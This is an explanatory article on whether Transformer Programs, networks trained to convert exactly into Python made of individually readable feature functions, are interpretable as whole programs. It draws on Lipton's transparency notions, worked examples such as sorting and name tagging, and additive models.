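# Is a program made of interpretable feature functions itself interpretable?

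## What is the disagreement about?

Interpretability research studies how trained machine-learning models arrive at their outputs. Neural networks are especially hard to interpret because their behaviour depends on thousands or billions of numbers set by training rather than chosen by a person. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, one branch of the field, try to reverse-engineer the procedure that a network carries out. Some do this by turning the network into a computer program, since people already know how to read programs.

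In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) trained networks under constraints that allow an exact conversion into Python, and called the results Transformer Programs. A reader can follow any single piece of such a program, but the whole program may run to hundreds or thousands of lines. Researchers disagree about how much a reader has understood if they can follow each piece but not the whole.

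### What a transformer computes

These networks are transformers, the architecture behind today's large language models. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or single characters, and represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers). At first, each vector encodes the token and its position in the sequence. The vectors then pass through a series of layers, each with two types of components.

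Attention heads move information between positions. A head computes three things from the vector at each position: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at one position with the keys at all the others, and the better the match, the more of that other position's value it brings over. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, write the pattern of matches as

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{(xW_Q)(xW_K)^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

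Here *x* is the table of vectors, with one row per position. The learned matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ produce the queries and keys, and $d_k$ is the length of a key. The softmax function turns each row of scores into positive weights that sum to one, so the entry in row *i* and column *j* is the weight that position *i* gives to position *j*. The head's output at position *i* is the average of the values, weighted by row *i*. If nearly all the weight in a row falls on one position, the head in effect copies information from that position. For instance, a head might copy each token into the next position.

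Feed-forward layers (or MLPs, for multilayer perceptrons) work on each position separately, computing new information from what is already there. Suppose the input is a string of brackets and a head has copied the previous bracket into each position. A feed-forward layer can then compare the two brackets and flag a mismatch such as "(}". Using one component's output as another's input is called composition.

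Components pass results to each other through the residual stream, the running store of values at each position. Every head and feed-forward layer reads from the store and adds its output to it. Lindner and colleagues describe the residual stream as a type of memory that earlier layers use to pass information to later ones, and they credit this picture to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). After the last layer, a classifier computes a total, called the class score, for each possible answer, and the model chooses the answer with the highest score.

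Friedman and colleagues point out that different heads in an ordinary transformer may write to the same part of the store, which makes it hard to tell what information one component passed to another.

### Writing the computation as a program

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduces RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language), a small programming language whose operations match the parts of a transformer. A RASP program starts with the input sequence, `tokens`, and a sequence called `indices` that numbers the positions from 0. Elementwise operations, such as adding 1 to every entry, correspond to feed-forward layers. Attention corresponds to two operations, `select` and `aggregate`. The `select` operation takes a sequence of keys, a sequence of queries and a predicate, which is the rule for which positions the head reads from. It returns a grid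 of true and false values with one row per query. For each row, `aggregate` averages the values at the positions marked true. If a row marks only one position, `aggregate` copies the value at that position, so a program can use it to move letters around.

Reversing a string takes five lines:

```
select_all = select(1, 1, ==)
length     = 1 / aggregate(select_all, indicator(indices == 0))
opp_index  = length - indices - 1
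flip       = select(indices, opp_index, ==)
reverse    = aggregate(flip, tokens)
```

The first two lines find the length of the input indirectly, because a transformer has no built-in way to count. The comparison 1 == 1 is always true, so `select_all` marks every position. The second line puts a 1 at position 0 and a 0 everywhere else, then averages these values. For "hey" the average is 1/3, and its reciprocal is the length, 3. The third line computes the number of each position's opposite. `flip` selects that opposite position, and `reverse` copies the letter there.

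| Position | Token | `opp_index` | Position that `flip` selects | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | h | 2 | 2 | y |
| 1 | e | 1 | 1 | e |
| 2 | y | 0 | 0 | h |

Each `aggregate` needs an attention head, and the last line depends on the result of the second, so the program fits a transformer with two layers and one head in each. Weiss and colleagues trained ordinary transformers of that size on the task, and the best of four reached 99.99 per cent test accuracy. With one layer removed, average accuracy fell to 23.1 per cent. The second-layer head in the trained network closely matched `flip`. The program's method for finding the length requires attention to be spread evenly over the input, but the network's first-layer head favoured the last position. The network had apparently computed the length in a different way, so the five lines describe its outputs correctly but get one of the steps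 wrong. Interpretability researchers call a description faithful only if it gets both the outputs and the steps right.

Here a person wrote the program first. Lindner and colleagues later built a compiler, Tracr, that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. Friedman and colleagues instead wanted to find the weights by training and then read off the program. They too give a short solution for reversing, again with two layers and one head in each. It finds the length from the position of an end-of-sequence marker and works on inputs of any length. Their training method did not find this solution. The best program it found, for inputs of at most eight tokens, has three layers with eight heads in each. That program gets 99.79 per cent of tokens right and takes 1,893 lines of Python, or 713 after automatic pruning.

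A person can hold the five-line program in mind and see why it must work for a string of any length. It is hard to imagine anyone doing the same with 713 lines, even if each line is easy to understand. Reversing a string is also an easy task, and Weiss and colleagues say they do not expect any researcher to write a strong language model in RASP or any other programming language.

### The claim and the concession

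In their closing discussion, Friedman and colleagues ask, "Are the programs interpretable?" They answer that a reader can trace how information flows between positions and components, and can inspect the program with ordinary tools such as debuggers. When the task is harder, they write, a reader can still make sense of the program by treating it as "a collection of individually interpretable feature functions, rather than a single interpretable algorithm". But they concede that "the learned programs can still be complicated and non-intuitive". They leave automatic analysis of such programs, and training methods that favour more interpretable ones, to future work.

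A feature function is a piece of a program that computes one value from the input or from earlier values. The example behind the claim comes from a program that labels names in Reuters news sentences as people, organisations, locations or miscellaneous. To see how it tells locations from organisations, Friedman and colleagues looked for features whose weights differ most between the two classes. Several of these are properties of the word itself. Another is the output of an attention head that copies a category of the preceding word into each position. If that category includes "at" and "In", the score for "location" goes up.

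Anyone who knows English can see why this would help. But they may still be unable to say how the program will label a particular name, because the other features add to the same totals and may outweigh this one. A smaller worry is that "the word before this one is a preposition" describes the feature only roughly. That description is a reader's interpretation, since training formed the category without naming it, and the category's most common members include "Saturday" and "match" as well as the prepositions.

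### Reading the parts and grasping the whole

The claim and the concession leave open whether a person can read each part, whether a person can understand the whole, and whether anyone needs to understand the whole once the parts are readable. Two people could agree that they can read every function in the news program but can't understand the program as a whole, and still disagree about whether to call it interpretable.

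Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, offers a vocabulary for the first two. He complained that researchers kept calling models interpretable without saying what they meant, and he split model transparency into three notions.

*Simulatability* concerns the entire model. In the strictest sense, a model is transparent if a person can contemplate all of it at once. In Lipton's working version, a person given the input and the model's parameters should be able to step through every calculation that leads to the prediction in reasonable time.

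*Decomposability* requires each part of a model (each input, parameter and calculation) to have an intuitive explanation. For example, a node in a decision tree might correspond to "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". Because this requirement includes the inputs, it rules out some models with anonymous or heavily engineered features.

*Algorithmic transparency* concerns the learning algorithm, not the model it produces. For a linear model, one can prove that training converges to a unique solution. Nobody can prove this for deep networks in general, and Transformer Programs do not obviously do better. For the algorithmic tasks, Friedman and colleagues trained each program from five random starting points and kept the best. Algorithmic transparency matters least to the dispute, which is about reading the program that training produces.

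In these terms, the claim about feature functions is a claim of decomposability. Lipton warns against accepting that notion blindly. He notes that a linear model's weight on flu vaccination might be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age, infancy or immunodeficiency. A weight can therefore look self-explanatory even though its meaning depends on what else is in the model. The class scores of a Transformer Program are the same sort of weighted sum, so the warning seems to apply to them too.

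Lipton observes that a model's total size can grow much faster than the work needed for one prediction. This complicates the idea of simulatability, and it matters a good deal for long programs. For example, a full decision tree that asks twenty yes-or-no questions before each answer has 2^20 end points, a little over a million. No one could survey the whole tree, but a person could easily check the twenty steps behind any single prediction. Lipton suggests that there may therefore be two types of simulatability, one based on the size of the whole model and the other on the computation for a single case.

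Transformer Programs fall somewhere in between. The predicate for an attention head is a list of branches, only one of which applies to a given query, so much of the code is idle on any one input. But every component runs on every input. The best reversing program has three layers, each with eight heads and two feed-forward components. To account fully for one output letter, a person has to consider all thirty components and the values they draw from other positions. That is tedious but possible. It would explain only one letter of one string, and the reader would still not know whether the program reverses the next string correctly.

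Lipton grants that "reasonable" time is subjective, but thinks human cognition is limited enough that people can disagree about it by only a few orders of magnitude. He concludes that linear models, rule-based systems and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable, and that an unwieldy list of rules could be less transparent than a compact neural network. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) agree in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey of roughly 400 contributions. They say a rule system with too many rules is not simulatable, even if each rule is simple, while a network consisting of a single perceptron, or artificial neuron, is. They also rank simulatability above decomposability: every simulatable model is decomposable, but a decomposable model is simulatable only if a person can reason about it as a whole. By that ranking, a long program of readable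 functions reaches a real level of transparency, but not the highest.

None of this settles whether the highest level is worth requiring. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, examined two learned programs, each with over 2,000 lines and 96 components, and concluded that understanding the full program takes more than reading each component separately. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) requires more generally that each part be describable on its own and that the composition of the parts equal the whole. If someone divides a model badly, even perfect descriptions of the parts won't explain what it does. An exact translation doesn't remove the difficulty either. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, found that translating an ordinary transformer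 faithfully can produce a program whose size is exponential in the number of layers.

The opposing view is that people seldom need to understand everything about a model. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) says that how much understanding is needed depends on the goal. Monitoring a model for one kind of behaviour might require understanding it only on a narrow range of tasks, while formal verification, a proof that the model meets a specification, might require understanding it on all of them. To find out why the news program keeps mistaking one football club for a city, an editor may need to understand only a handful of feature functions, but to guarantee that it will never make that kind of mistake, she needs to know how all the functions combine.

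## How is a transformer turned into a collection of feature functions?

Tracr turns a RASP program into transformer weights, but when Friedman and colleagues began their work, there was no clear way to turn an arbitrary trained transformer into a program. They avoided this problem by restricting the transformer before training, so that training could choose only among weights that correspond to a program. A fixed procedure can then convert the trained weights into code.

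Friedman and colleagues restricted how the parts of the network store and pass on information, and what each part may compute. In a conference talk the same year, they described the result as a "discrete feature extractor" followed by a "continuous feature classifier". The extractor becomes the Python program, in which each function computes one feature. The classifier adds up the features to choose an answer and remains a table of numbers.

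### Named variables

In a Transformer Program, each position in the residual stream holds a fixed list of named variables, and each variable has its own block of columns. A categorical variable takes one of *k* values, so its block has *k* columns, with a 1 in the column for the current value and 0 in the rest. For tasks with a small vocabulary, the list starts with two variables, `tokens` and `positions`. Every component then adds one new variable without changing the existing ones. A model with *L* layers of *H* attention heads and no other components therefore ends with 2 + *LH* variables at each position.

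Reading from the store is just as restricted. Each head has three gates, one each for its query, key and value, and each gate picks out exactly one variable. If there are *m* variables to choose from, a gate consists of *m* numbers, π₁ to πₘ, one of which is 1 while the others are 0. The matrix that reads from the store is then

$$W=\begin{bmatrix}\pi_1 I_k\\ \vdots\\ \pi_m I_k\end{bmatrix},\qquad \pi_j\in\{0,1\},\qquad \sum_{j=1}^{m}\pi_j=1$$

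where $I_k$ is the identity matrix. Multiplying the store by *W* returns the chosen variable unchanged and drops everything else. In an ordinary transformer, the same matrix could mix all the columns in any proportion. Here, a person can look at the three gates and know that a head compares, say, `positions` with `tokens` and copies `tokens`, and that no other variable affects its output.

### Rules, counts and lookup tables

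The second restriction applies to what a component does with the variables it reads. A categorical head matches queries to keys with a predicate matrix, a *k*-by-*k* table of 0s and 1s with exactly one 1 in each row. The row stands for a value of the query, and the 1 marks the key value that it matches. The head's table of matches is

$$S=(xW_Q)\,W_{\text{predicate}}\,(xW_K)^{T}$$

so $S_{ij}$ is 1 if position *j* holds the value that position *i* is looking for, and 0 otherwise.

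The head then reads from a single position. If several positions match, it reads from the closest one, counting its own position as the farthest away. If none match, it reads from the first position, which holds a start-of-sequence marker. An ordinary head averages over many positions, and an average of categories would not be a category. Because this head reads from only one position, its output is always another categorical variable, which later components can read in the same way.

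Allowing only one 1 per row keeps each rule short but makes some simple rules hard to express, such as "less than", where a query of 5 should match all of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Friedman and colleagues kept the limit because, when they allowed several 1s per row in preliminary experiments, the models were about as accurate but the programs were harder to understand.

Copying one value at a time is a poor way to count, so they added numerical heads. These match queries to keys by the same kind of rule but add up the values at all the matching positions:

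$$\text{output}_i=\sum_{j}S_{ij}\,\text{var}[j]$$

The simplest variable to add up is `ones`, which is 1 everywhere. If the rule matches each letter to itself, the sum is the number of times the letter appears. For "abbc", the head produces 1, 2, 2, 1. Since inputs have a maximum length, the count is a whole number in a known range.

Feed-forward layers are the least constrained. During training, each component is an ordinary small neural network, except that it can read only two variables and must output one category. Two categorical inputs, each with *k* possible values, give only *k*² cases, so we can run the network on every case and record its outputs in a lookup table. The table completely describes what the network computes, so its internal workings no longer matter.

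A program for the task Dyck-2 combines several of these parts. The input is a string of round and curly brackets, and at each position the program must decide whether the string so far is balanced, could still become balanced, or is already invalid. A first-layer head copies the previous bracket into each position. A lookup table takes that bracket and the current one, and returns 13 if they form "(}" or "{)". A second-layer head then looks for a 13 and so passes information about the error to other positions. This is easy to follow once someone has worked out that 13 means "mismatched pair", but the number is arbitrary. At position 3, however, the second-layer head looks for a 4 instead, a category that covers several other pairs of brackets, and it isn't obvious why.

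### Training, extraction and class scores

Gradient descent trains a network by changing its weights in small steps, so it can't directly train a gate that must be 0 or 1. Trying every combination is infeasible even for tiny models. A head that chooses between two variables with ten values each has 2³ settings for its gates and 10¹⁰ for its predicate, or 80 billion combinations.

Friedman and colleagues therefore trained a probability distribution over the choices, using a technique called Gumbel-Softmax. Each option *i* has a learned score $\phi_i$. At every training step, the method adds random noise $g_i$ to the scores and turns the results into weights:

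$$y_i=\frac{\exp\left((\phi_i+g_i)/\tau\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left((\phi_j+g_j)/\tau\right)}$$

The temperature τ controls how strongly a gate favors the variable with the highest noisy score. If two variables score 1.0 and 0.4, a temperature of 3.0 gives them weights of 0.55 and 0.45, so the head reads a blend of both. At 0.01, practically all the weight falls on the first. Training lowered the temperature at each step from 3.0 to 0.01, so the network began with mixtures that gradient descent can adjust and ended close to a set of definite choices.

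After training, the method picks the most probable option for each choice to produce a discrete network. The Python program computes exactly what this network computes, but it may not match the network from earlier in training, before the choices were discrete. Lee and colleagues later found that accuracy can fall as the choices become discrete.

The conversion to Python is mechanical. Each head becomes a predicate function with a branch for each query value, followed by a call to a library function that finds the closest match. Each feed-forward component becomes a lookup table. To make the code shorter, the converter merges branches that lead to the same key value, removes branches that can never run, and makes each lookup table's most common output its default. Where it can, it also replaces numeric codes with the letters or words they stand for.

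The classifier is the one part that keeps arbitrary real numbers. It has a weight for every combination of a variable, a value and a possible answer. If $x_v(i)$ is the value of categorical variable *v* at position *i*, and $n_u(i)$ is a count, the class score of answer *c* is

$$\text{score}_c(i)=\sum_v w_c[v,x_v(i)]+\sum_u w_c[u]\,n_u(i)$$

All the features go into this sum, including intermediate values that another function also reads.

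The most accurate Sort model that uses counting has 26 categorical variables with eight values each and eight possible outputs, which makes more than 1,600 weights, not including those for the counts. Each weight is easy to inspect on its own, but a table of that size is too large for a person to read from top to bottom as a program.

### Two heads, one algorithm

The clearest published example comes from a toy task. The input alternates between letters and numbers and ends with a letter, as in "a1b2b2a". The model should output the number that followed that letter earlier, which here is 1, or a token meaning "unknown" if the letter is new. Friedman and colleagues trained a two-layer model with one attention head per layer and no feed-forward components.

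The first head uses `positions` for both query and key, and its rule matches each position to the one before. It copies `tokens`, so each position also holds the previous token. The second head uses `tokens` as its query and the first head's output as its key. At a letter, it looks for an earlier position whose previous token was the same letter and copies the token there.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
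|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | a | 1 | b | 2 | b | 2 | a |
| First head's output | start | a | 1 | b | 2 | b | 2 |
| Second head's output at letters | start | | start | | 2 | | 1 |

At position 7, the second head attends to position 2, because the token before position 2 was "a", and copies the 1. At positions 1 and 3, the letters are new, so no position matches and the head copies the start marker. The classifier presumably outputs "unknown" when it receives that marker.

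The program answered every example in the test set correctly. Elhage and colleagues had identified the same two-step pattern, known as an induction head, in ordinary transformers. Because the program has only two functions, a reader can see what each one does and why they solve the task together.

Even here, the short description leaves out an exception in the published code, which matches position 9 to position 0 instead of position 8. Position 9 is the last one in these inputs, so no later position looks up the value stored there, and the exception doesn't affect the algorithm. A reader has to understand the second head to know that the exception in the first is harmless.

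### Sorting by many partial rules

Sorting produced a very different sort of program. Friedman and colleagues examined a model with two layers of four heads that puts short strings of digits in order with more than 99 per cent accuracy. Its code runs to about 300 lines, not counting the classifier's weights. One of its first-layer heads uses the position as its query, and its predicate fixes which digit to look for from there:

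| Position | Digit that the head looks for |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3 |
| 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 3 to 6 | 4 |
| 7 | 0 |

If that digit occurs anywhere in the input, the head copies it into the position. Otherwise it copies the start marker.

Position 0 holds the start marker, and position 7, if the input is that long, holds the end marker. These markers don't need sorting, so only the two middle rows matter much. At positions 1 and 2, the head checks whether the input contains a 1 anywhere, and if it does, the classifier raises the score for answering 1 there. At positions 3 to 6, they do the same for 4.

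This makes sense as a rule of thumb. The digits run from 0 to 4, so if there is a 1 in the input, it will probably end up near the front of the sorted string, and a 4 will end up near the back. But the head doesn't find out how many smaller digits there are, and without that it can't know where the 1 belongs. Take the input 3 1 4 2 4 0:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
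| Input | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Digit that the head looks for and finds | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Correct answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The head favours the right answer at positions 2, 5 and 6 and the wrong one at positions 1, 3 and 4. For the program to sort this string correctly, other features have to outweigh the head at exactly the three positions where it is wrong. How they do that depends on what the other heads detect and on the sizes of their weights, and can't be learned from this head's code.

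The head is nevertheless a good example of an individually interpretable feature function. Anyone who reads the code and the weights can say what it detects, which answers it supports and why that helps on average. Friedman and colleagues found "both brittle heuristics and sensible strategies" in the programs they read, and this head seems to have elements of both.

People already knew a much simpler way for a transformer to sort. In the RASP program by Weiss and colleagues, each token counts the tokens in the input that are smaller than itself, plus any equal tokens that come before it. That count is the token's position in the sorted string, starting from 0, so a second step moves it there. For 3 1 4 2 4 0, the counts are 3, 1, 4, 2, 5 and 0. The program needs two layers with one head each, takes about a dozen lines, and works for any length and any alphabet. A reader who understands the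 two steps can see that the program must always sort correctly.

But the first step relies on "less than", which a predicate matrix with a single 1 per row can't easily express. The limit that makes each head easy to read therefore also makes it harder to express the sorting program that is easiest to understand as a whole. That probably isn't the only reason for the mix of heuristics. Friedman and colleagues blame the training method more than the restrictions, since for many tasks, such as reversing a string, they could write a perfect Transformer Program by hand that training failed to find.

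Ordinary transformers don't necessarily learn the human-written method either. Weiss and colleagues trained some on sorting and found that one layer was enough. They concluded from the fairly even attention that these networks had learned to count how often each token occurs and then use the counts to compute the answer at each position. This is close to bucket sort, which is also a short algorithm. A feed-forward component in a Transformer Program reads only two variables, so it could not read all the counts at once.

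### Telling places from organisations

Friedman and colleagues trained the program that labels names on CoNLL-2003, a standard dataset with about 14,000 training sentences from Reuters. The labels show whether a word begins a name, continues one or is not part of a name, and they include the type of name.

Giving each of the 10,000 words in the vocabulary its own value would make the predicates enormous, so the model represents each word with four categorical variables of 32 values each. Training assigns the values, starting from GloVe vectors, an existing set of numerical word representations. A reader finds out what a value means by listing the words that have it. For the variable `Var3`, one value covers "Australia", "France", "Spain" and "England", and is easy to name. Another covers "Akram", "TORONTO", "BALTIMORE" and "BOSTON", which are all North American cities except "Akram". A third,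 whose list starts with "second", "told", "b", "did" and "spokesman", is hard to name.

Organisations and places are easy to confuse, partly because a club often has the same name as its city. Many of the features that Friedman and colleagues ranked highest for separating the two describe the word itself. These features can't show whether a name such as "Leeds" refers to the city or the football club, because the word is the same in both cases.

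The head that copies one category of the preceding word, its `Var3` value, can help here. It finds that word by the same rule as the first head in the toy task. In a phrase such as "at Leeds", the preposition suggests that the name means the city. But "Saturday" has the same `Var3` value as "at", so the head raises the score for "location" equally when a name comes straight after "Saturday".

The program collects clues about a word and its neighbours, and the classifier adds them up. There is no overall procedure like counting the smaller digits. That may suit the task, since nobody has a short exact rule for recognising names, and a person would probably also describe it as weighing up clues. It seems fairer to accept a collection of features as the explanation here than for sorting, where a short exact rule exists.

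A second language example shows how to follow the sum for a single input. In the TREC dataset, a model must sort questions by the type of answer they call for. Friedman and colleagues took a question beginning "how many people" and broke the class scores down by word and then by feature. The features of the word "world" favour "location", but features that attention heads copied from other words favour "number", which is the right type. One of those heads generally copies a property of the first or fourth word, and the early words of a question tend to reveal its type. The value it copied here covers "how", "when", "year" and "date", but also "are", "for" and "there".

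### Accuracy and length

The table gives the 2023 results for the seven algorithmic tasks, all from Weiss and colleagues. Inputs were at most eight tokens long, or sixteen for the two bracket tasks. Accuracy is measured per token. The line counts are for the best program on each task, before and after the automatic shortening described above.

| Task | Required output | Layers | Heads per layer | Accuracy (%) | Lines before | Lines after |
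|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse | The string backwards | 3 | 8 | 99.79 | 1,893 | 713 |
| Histogram | How often each token occurs | 1 | 4 | 100.0 | 324 | 160 |
| Double histogram | How many distinct tokens occur equally often | 3 | 4 | 98.40 | 1,309 | 423 |
| Sort | The tokens in order | 3 | 8 | 99.83 | 1,503 | 635 |
| Most-Freq | The distinct tokens, most frequent first | 3 | 8 | 75.69 | 1,880 | 666 |
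| Dyck-1 | Whether brackets of one type balance | 3 | 8 | 99.30 | 9,975 | 892 |
| Dyck-2 | The same with two types | 3 | 4 | 99.09 | 5,406 | 733 |

Friedman and colleagues' programs exceeded 99 per cent accuracy on five of the seven tasks, and their one clear failure was Most-Freq. When the researchers increased the vocabulary size and maximum length to sixteen, accuracy dropped on most tasks, and in the hardest setting the programs were more than 50 percentage points less accurate than standard transformers.

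The Dyck-1 program shrank from 9,975 lines to 892. Lookup tables probably account for most of the difference. At higher layers, a numerical head can add up earlier counts, so with sixteen tokens its output can be as high as 256, and a table that reads two such numbers has tens of thousands of possible cases. Most of these cases will share an output or never occur. The shorter program computes the same thing, so the longer one was more tedious to read but no more complicated in that sense.

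A long program also does not prove that the task needs one. When Friedman and colleagues removed the numerical variables in a separate experiment, accuracy on Histogram fell to 83.20 per cent, as expected for a counting task, but accuracy on Sort rose to 99.99 per cent with only two heads in each layer. Their method therefore found a smaller and more accurate Sort program than the one in the table.

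On the Reuters names, the Transformer Program did better than a standard transformer that also started from GloVe vectors. Precision is the share of a model's marked names that are correct, recall is the share of true names it finds, and F1 combines the two.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common label for each word | 82.8 | 55.1 | 66.2 |
| Standard transformer | 80.4 | 62.7 | 70.5 |
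| Transformer Program | 81.0 | 71.8 | 76.1 |

Nearly all of the advantage is in recall. Friedman and colleagues describe the performance only as "on par", which is sensible given how small both models are. The gain over the first row matters more for the claim about feature functions, because it suggests that the features based on neighbouring words contribute to performance.

The text-classification results are less informative about this. The Transformer Program came within one point of the standard transformer on three datasets, and on TREC it scored 85.6 per cent to the standard transformer's 88.6. However, on two of the four datasets, a model that ignores word order scored slightly higher than the standard transformer and came within half a point of the Transformer Program.

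### Reading the code with a debugger

To understand one function in these programs, a reader sometimes has to understand others first, because many functions use the outputs of earlier ones. In the slides for their talk, Friedman and colleagues report that in three-layer programs for the algorithmic tasks, every categorical head in the first layer copies a token or a position, the only values available at that point. In the third layer, 58 per cent of the categorical heads copy the output of an earlier head and another 17 per cent copy the output of a feed-forward component.

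Friedman and colleagues acknowledged in the talk that code can still be difficult to understand, but pointed to tools programmers already have for this. Since the extracted program is ordinary Python, a reader can run it on a test input in a debugger, pause it at any line, inspect the intermediate variables and add comments to the code. These variables have names and, where the converter could work them out, values such as letters or brackets, whereas pausing an ordinary transformer would show only vectors of unlabelled numbers.

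They tried this on a Sort program and found a second-layer head that reads a value written by a first-layer head. Together, the two heads carry a token from an early position to later ones and a token from a late position to earlier ones. Someone who read the second head alone would see only that it copies another head's output. The debugger makes the connection easier to find, but the reader still has to decide which heads to look at together and work out how moving these tokens helps with sorting.

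## Why might understanding each part be enough?

Friedman and colleagues mention the idea of a collection of feature functions only briefly, and they don't spell out why readable functions should make a readable program. The argument would presumably run as follows:

1. A reader can understand each feature function in the program.
2. A reader can understand the rule that combines the functions' outputs into an answer.
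3. The program contains nothing besides the feature functions and this rule.
4. So whatever the program does, a reader can explain it in terms of things they already understand.

Transformer Programs have a real advantage over ordinary networks on the third premise. Someone who has worked out what fifty components of an ordinary network do may not know how much the rest of the network contributes. The Python version of a Transformer Program leaves nothing out, because the conversion is exact. The second premise also seems to hold, since the classifier only adds up points and picks the highest total. The first is more doubtful, given word categories like the one that begins with "second", "told" and "b", but many of the functions do satisfy it.

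Most of the trouble is in step 4. "Whatever the program does" could mean its answer to one particular input or a general fact about the program, such as that it never labels a city as a person. Both follow from the parts. But a person can understand the parts without being able to work out everything that follows from them, just as someone can know how every chess piece moves without knowing whether White can force a win. Working out the answer to a single input is fairly easy, because the reader can run the program and follow along, but working out general facts can be very hard.

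### What a sum reveals

The argument works best when the program adds up its features. The score for answer *c* on input *x* is then

$$s_c(x)=b_c+\sum_i w_{c,i}\big(f_i(x)\big)$$

where $f_i(x)$ is the value of the *i*th feature, $w_{c,i}$ is a table or curve that turns this value into points for answer *c*, and $b_c$ is a constant that the answer starts with. The class scores of a Transformer Program have this form.

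For example, a program might use three yes-or-no features to decide whether a name is a location or an organisation. The features and numbers here are made up. Each feature adds the points below if its value is yes and nothing if it is no.

| | Points for "location" | Points for "organisation" | Change in location's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting constant | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| The previous word is a preposition | 3 | 0 | +3 |
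| The word is on a list of cities | 3 | 1 | +2 |
| The next word is a verb such as "beat" | −1 | 4 | −5 |

In "at Leeds on Saturday", the first two features are present. Location gets 3 + 3 = 6 points and organisation gets 1 + 1 = 2, so the program outputs "location". In "Leeds beat Everton", the last two features are present. Organisation gets 6 points and location gets 2, so the program outputs "organisation".

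For any input, this table shows exactly how many points each feature contributed and which ones decided the result. It also shows the effect of changing one feature while the others stay the same. For example, adding a verb such as "beat" reduces location's lead by 5 on every input, so the reader doesn't have to look at the other features first.

The reader does have to look at them to find out whether the answer changes. Losing 5 points turns a lead of 4 into a deficit, but makes no difference to a name that the program already labels as an organisation. To find out which inputs count as locations, the reader has to go through the combinations:

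| Preposition before? | On the list of cities? | Location's lead, no such verb after | Location's lead, such a verb after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | −1 | −6 |
| Yes | No | 2 | −3 |
| No | Yes | 1 | −4 |
| Yes | Yes | 4 | −1 |

The program answers "location" when no such verb follows and at least one of the other two features is present. This rule is simple, but no single row of the first table contains it. The rule also depends on the sizes of the numbers. If the verb changed location's lead by −3 instead of −5, each feature would still shift the lead in the same direction, but the program would answer "location" when all three features are present, so the rule would need an exception.

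Three features have only eight combinations. The Sort program with 26 categorical variables of eight values each has 8^26, or about 3 × 10^23, combinations. Many of these never occur, because the variables all depend on the same short string, but a reader can't tell which ones from the weights.

Because of that dependence, it may be impossible to edit a sentence so that only one feature changes, even though this is easy to do in the formula. If several features depend on the preceding word, replacing "at" with "the" could change all of them. The formula still gives the right total for the new sentence, but the reader has to add up several changes to get it.

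### Additive models

Statisticians have worked with sums like this, called generalized additive models, since the 1980s. In the basic version, each feature function takes one column of a table as input, such as a patient's age, and the model adds up the results. A reader can plot each term as a curve and see, for instance, how the predicted risk rises with age.

Yin Lou, Rich Caruana and Johannes Gehrke argued in 2012 that these models can be more accurate than linear ones because each curve can take any shape. They also argued that people can still understand the features one at a time, since the features do not interact. Their case for readability is close to the argument above, with a sum as the combining rule.

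The best-known example is a model of the risk of dying from pneumonia, which Caruana and colleagues described in 2015. The model predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma than for other patients. Doctors could explain this. Hospitals tended to send pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. The pattern in the records was real, but using the model to decide whom to send home would have endangered patients with asthma. Because the model was additive, someone could see the problem in a single term and correct it without retraining the rest.

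This is a strong point in favour of reading parts, because nobody had to understand the whole model to find a fault that could have killed people. But the doctors needed to know how hospitals treat asthma, which they couldn't have learned from the term itself. In *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI*, Tull, Lorenz and colleagues (2024) distinguish questions about a model from questions about the world. Even if a model predicted strokes perfectly from age, profession, exercise and body mass index, they say, it would be foolish to use each feature's influence on the prediction to decide how to prevent a stroke, since changing one of these things in real life may change the others. Likewise, the asthma term explains the model correctly but is wrong as a description of what asthma does to people.

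Correlated features make single terms even harder to interpret. Suppose a nurse and a doctor each record whether a patient has a fever, and they nearly always agree. One model adds 3 points if the nurse records a fever and doesn't use the doctor's record. Another adds 5 points if the nurse records a fever and subtracts 2 if the doctor does. The two models make the same prediction whenever the records agree, so the training data provides little basis for choosing between them. Yet in the second model, a fever in the doctor's record appears to protect the patient. Lipton's example of the flu vaccination has the same problem.

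Correlation between features can also make a correction incomplete. If the hospital's records include asthma medication, the medication term may account for some of the lower predicted risk, and setting the asthma term to zero would not remove that part.

None of this refutes the argument in its original form. The second fever model does subtract 2 points, and a reader who knows that can explain its predictions correctly. But it is a mistake to treat a term as a fact about fever. People who praise the readability of additive models often want to understand both the model and the thing it models, and the terms reliably explain only the model.

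There is also some evidence that additive models perform well in practice. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets. Nine of the methods predict quantities, and seven sort cases into two classes. The Explainable Boosting Machine, a type of additive model, was among the best at predicting quantities, along with symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data. For classification, they found no stable ranking. They class additive models as decomposable and single decision trees as simulatable, but they did not test whether people understood either. They compared the methods on accuracy because, they explain, there is no consistent and objective way to compare interpretability across such different models.

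### Features written by a language model

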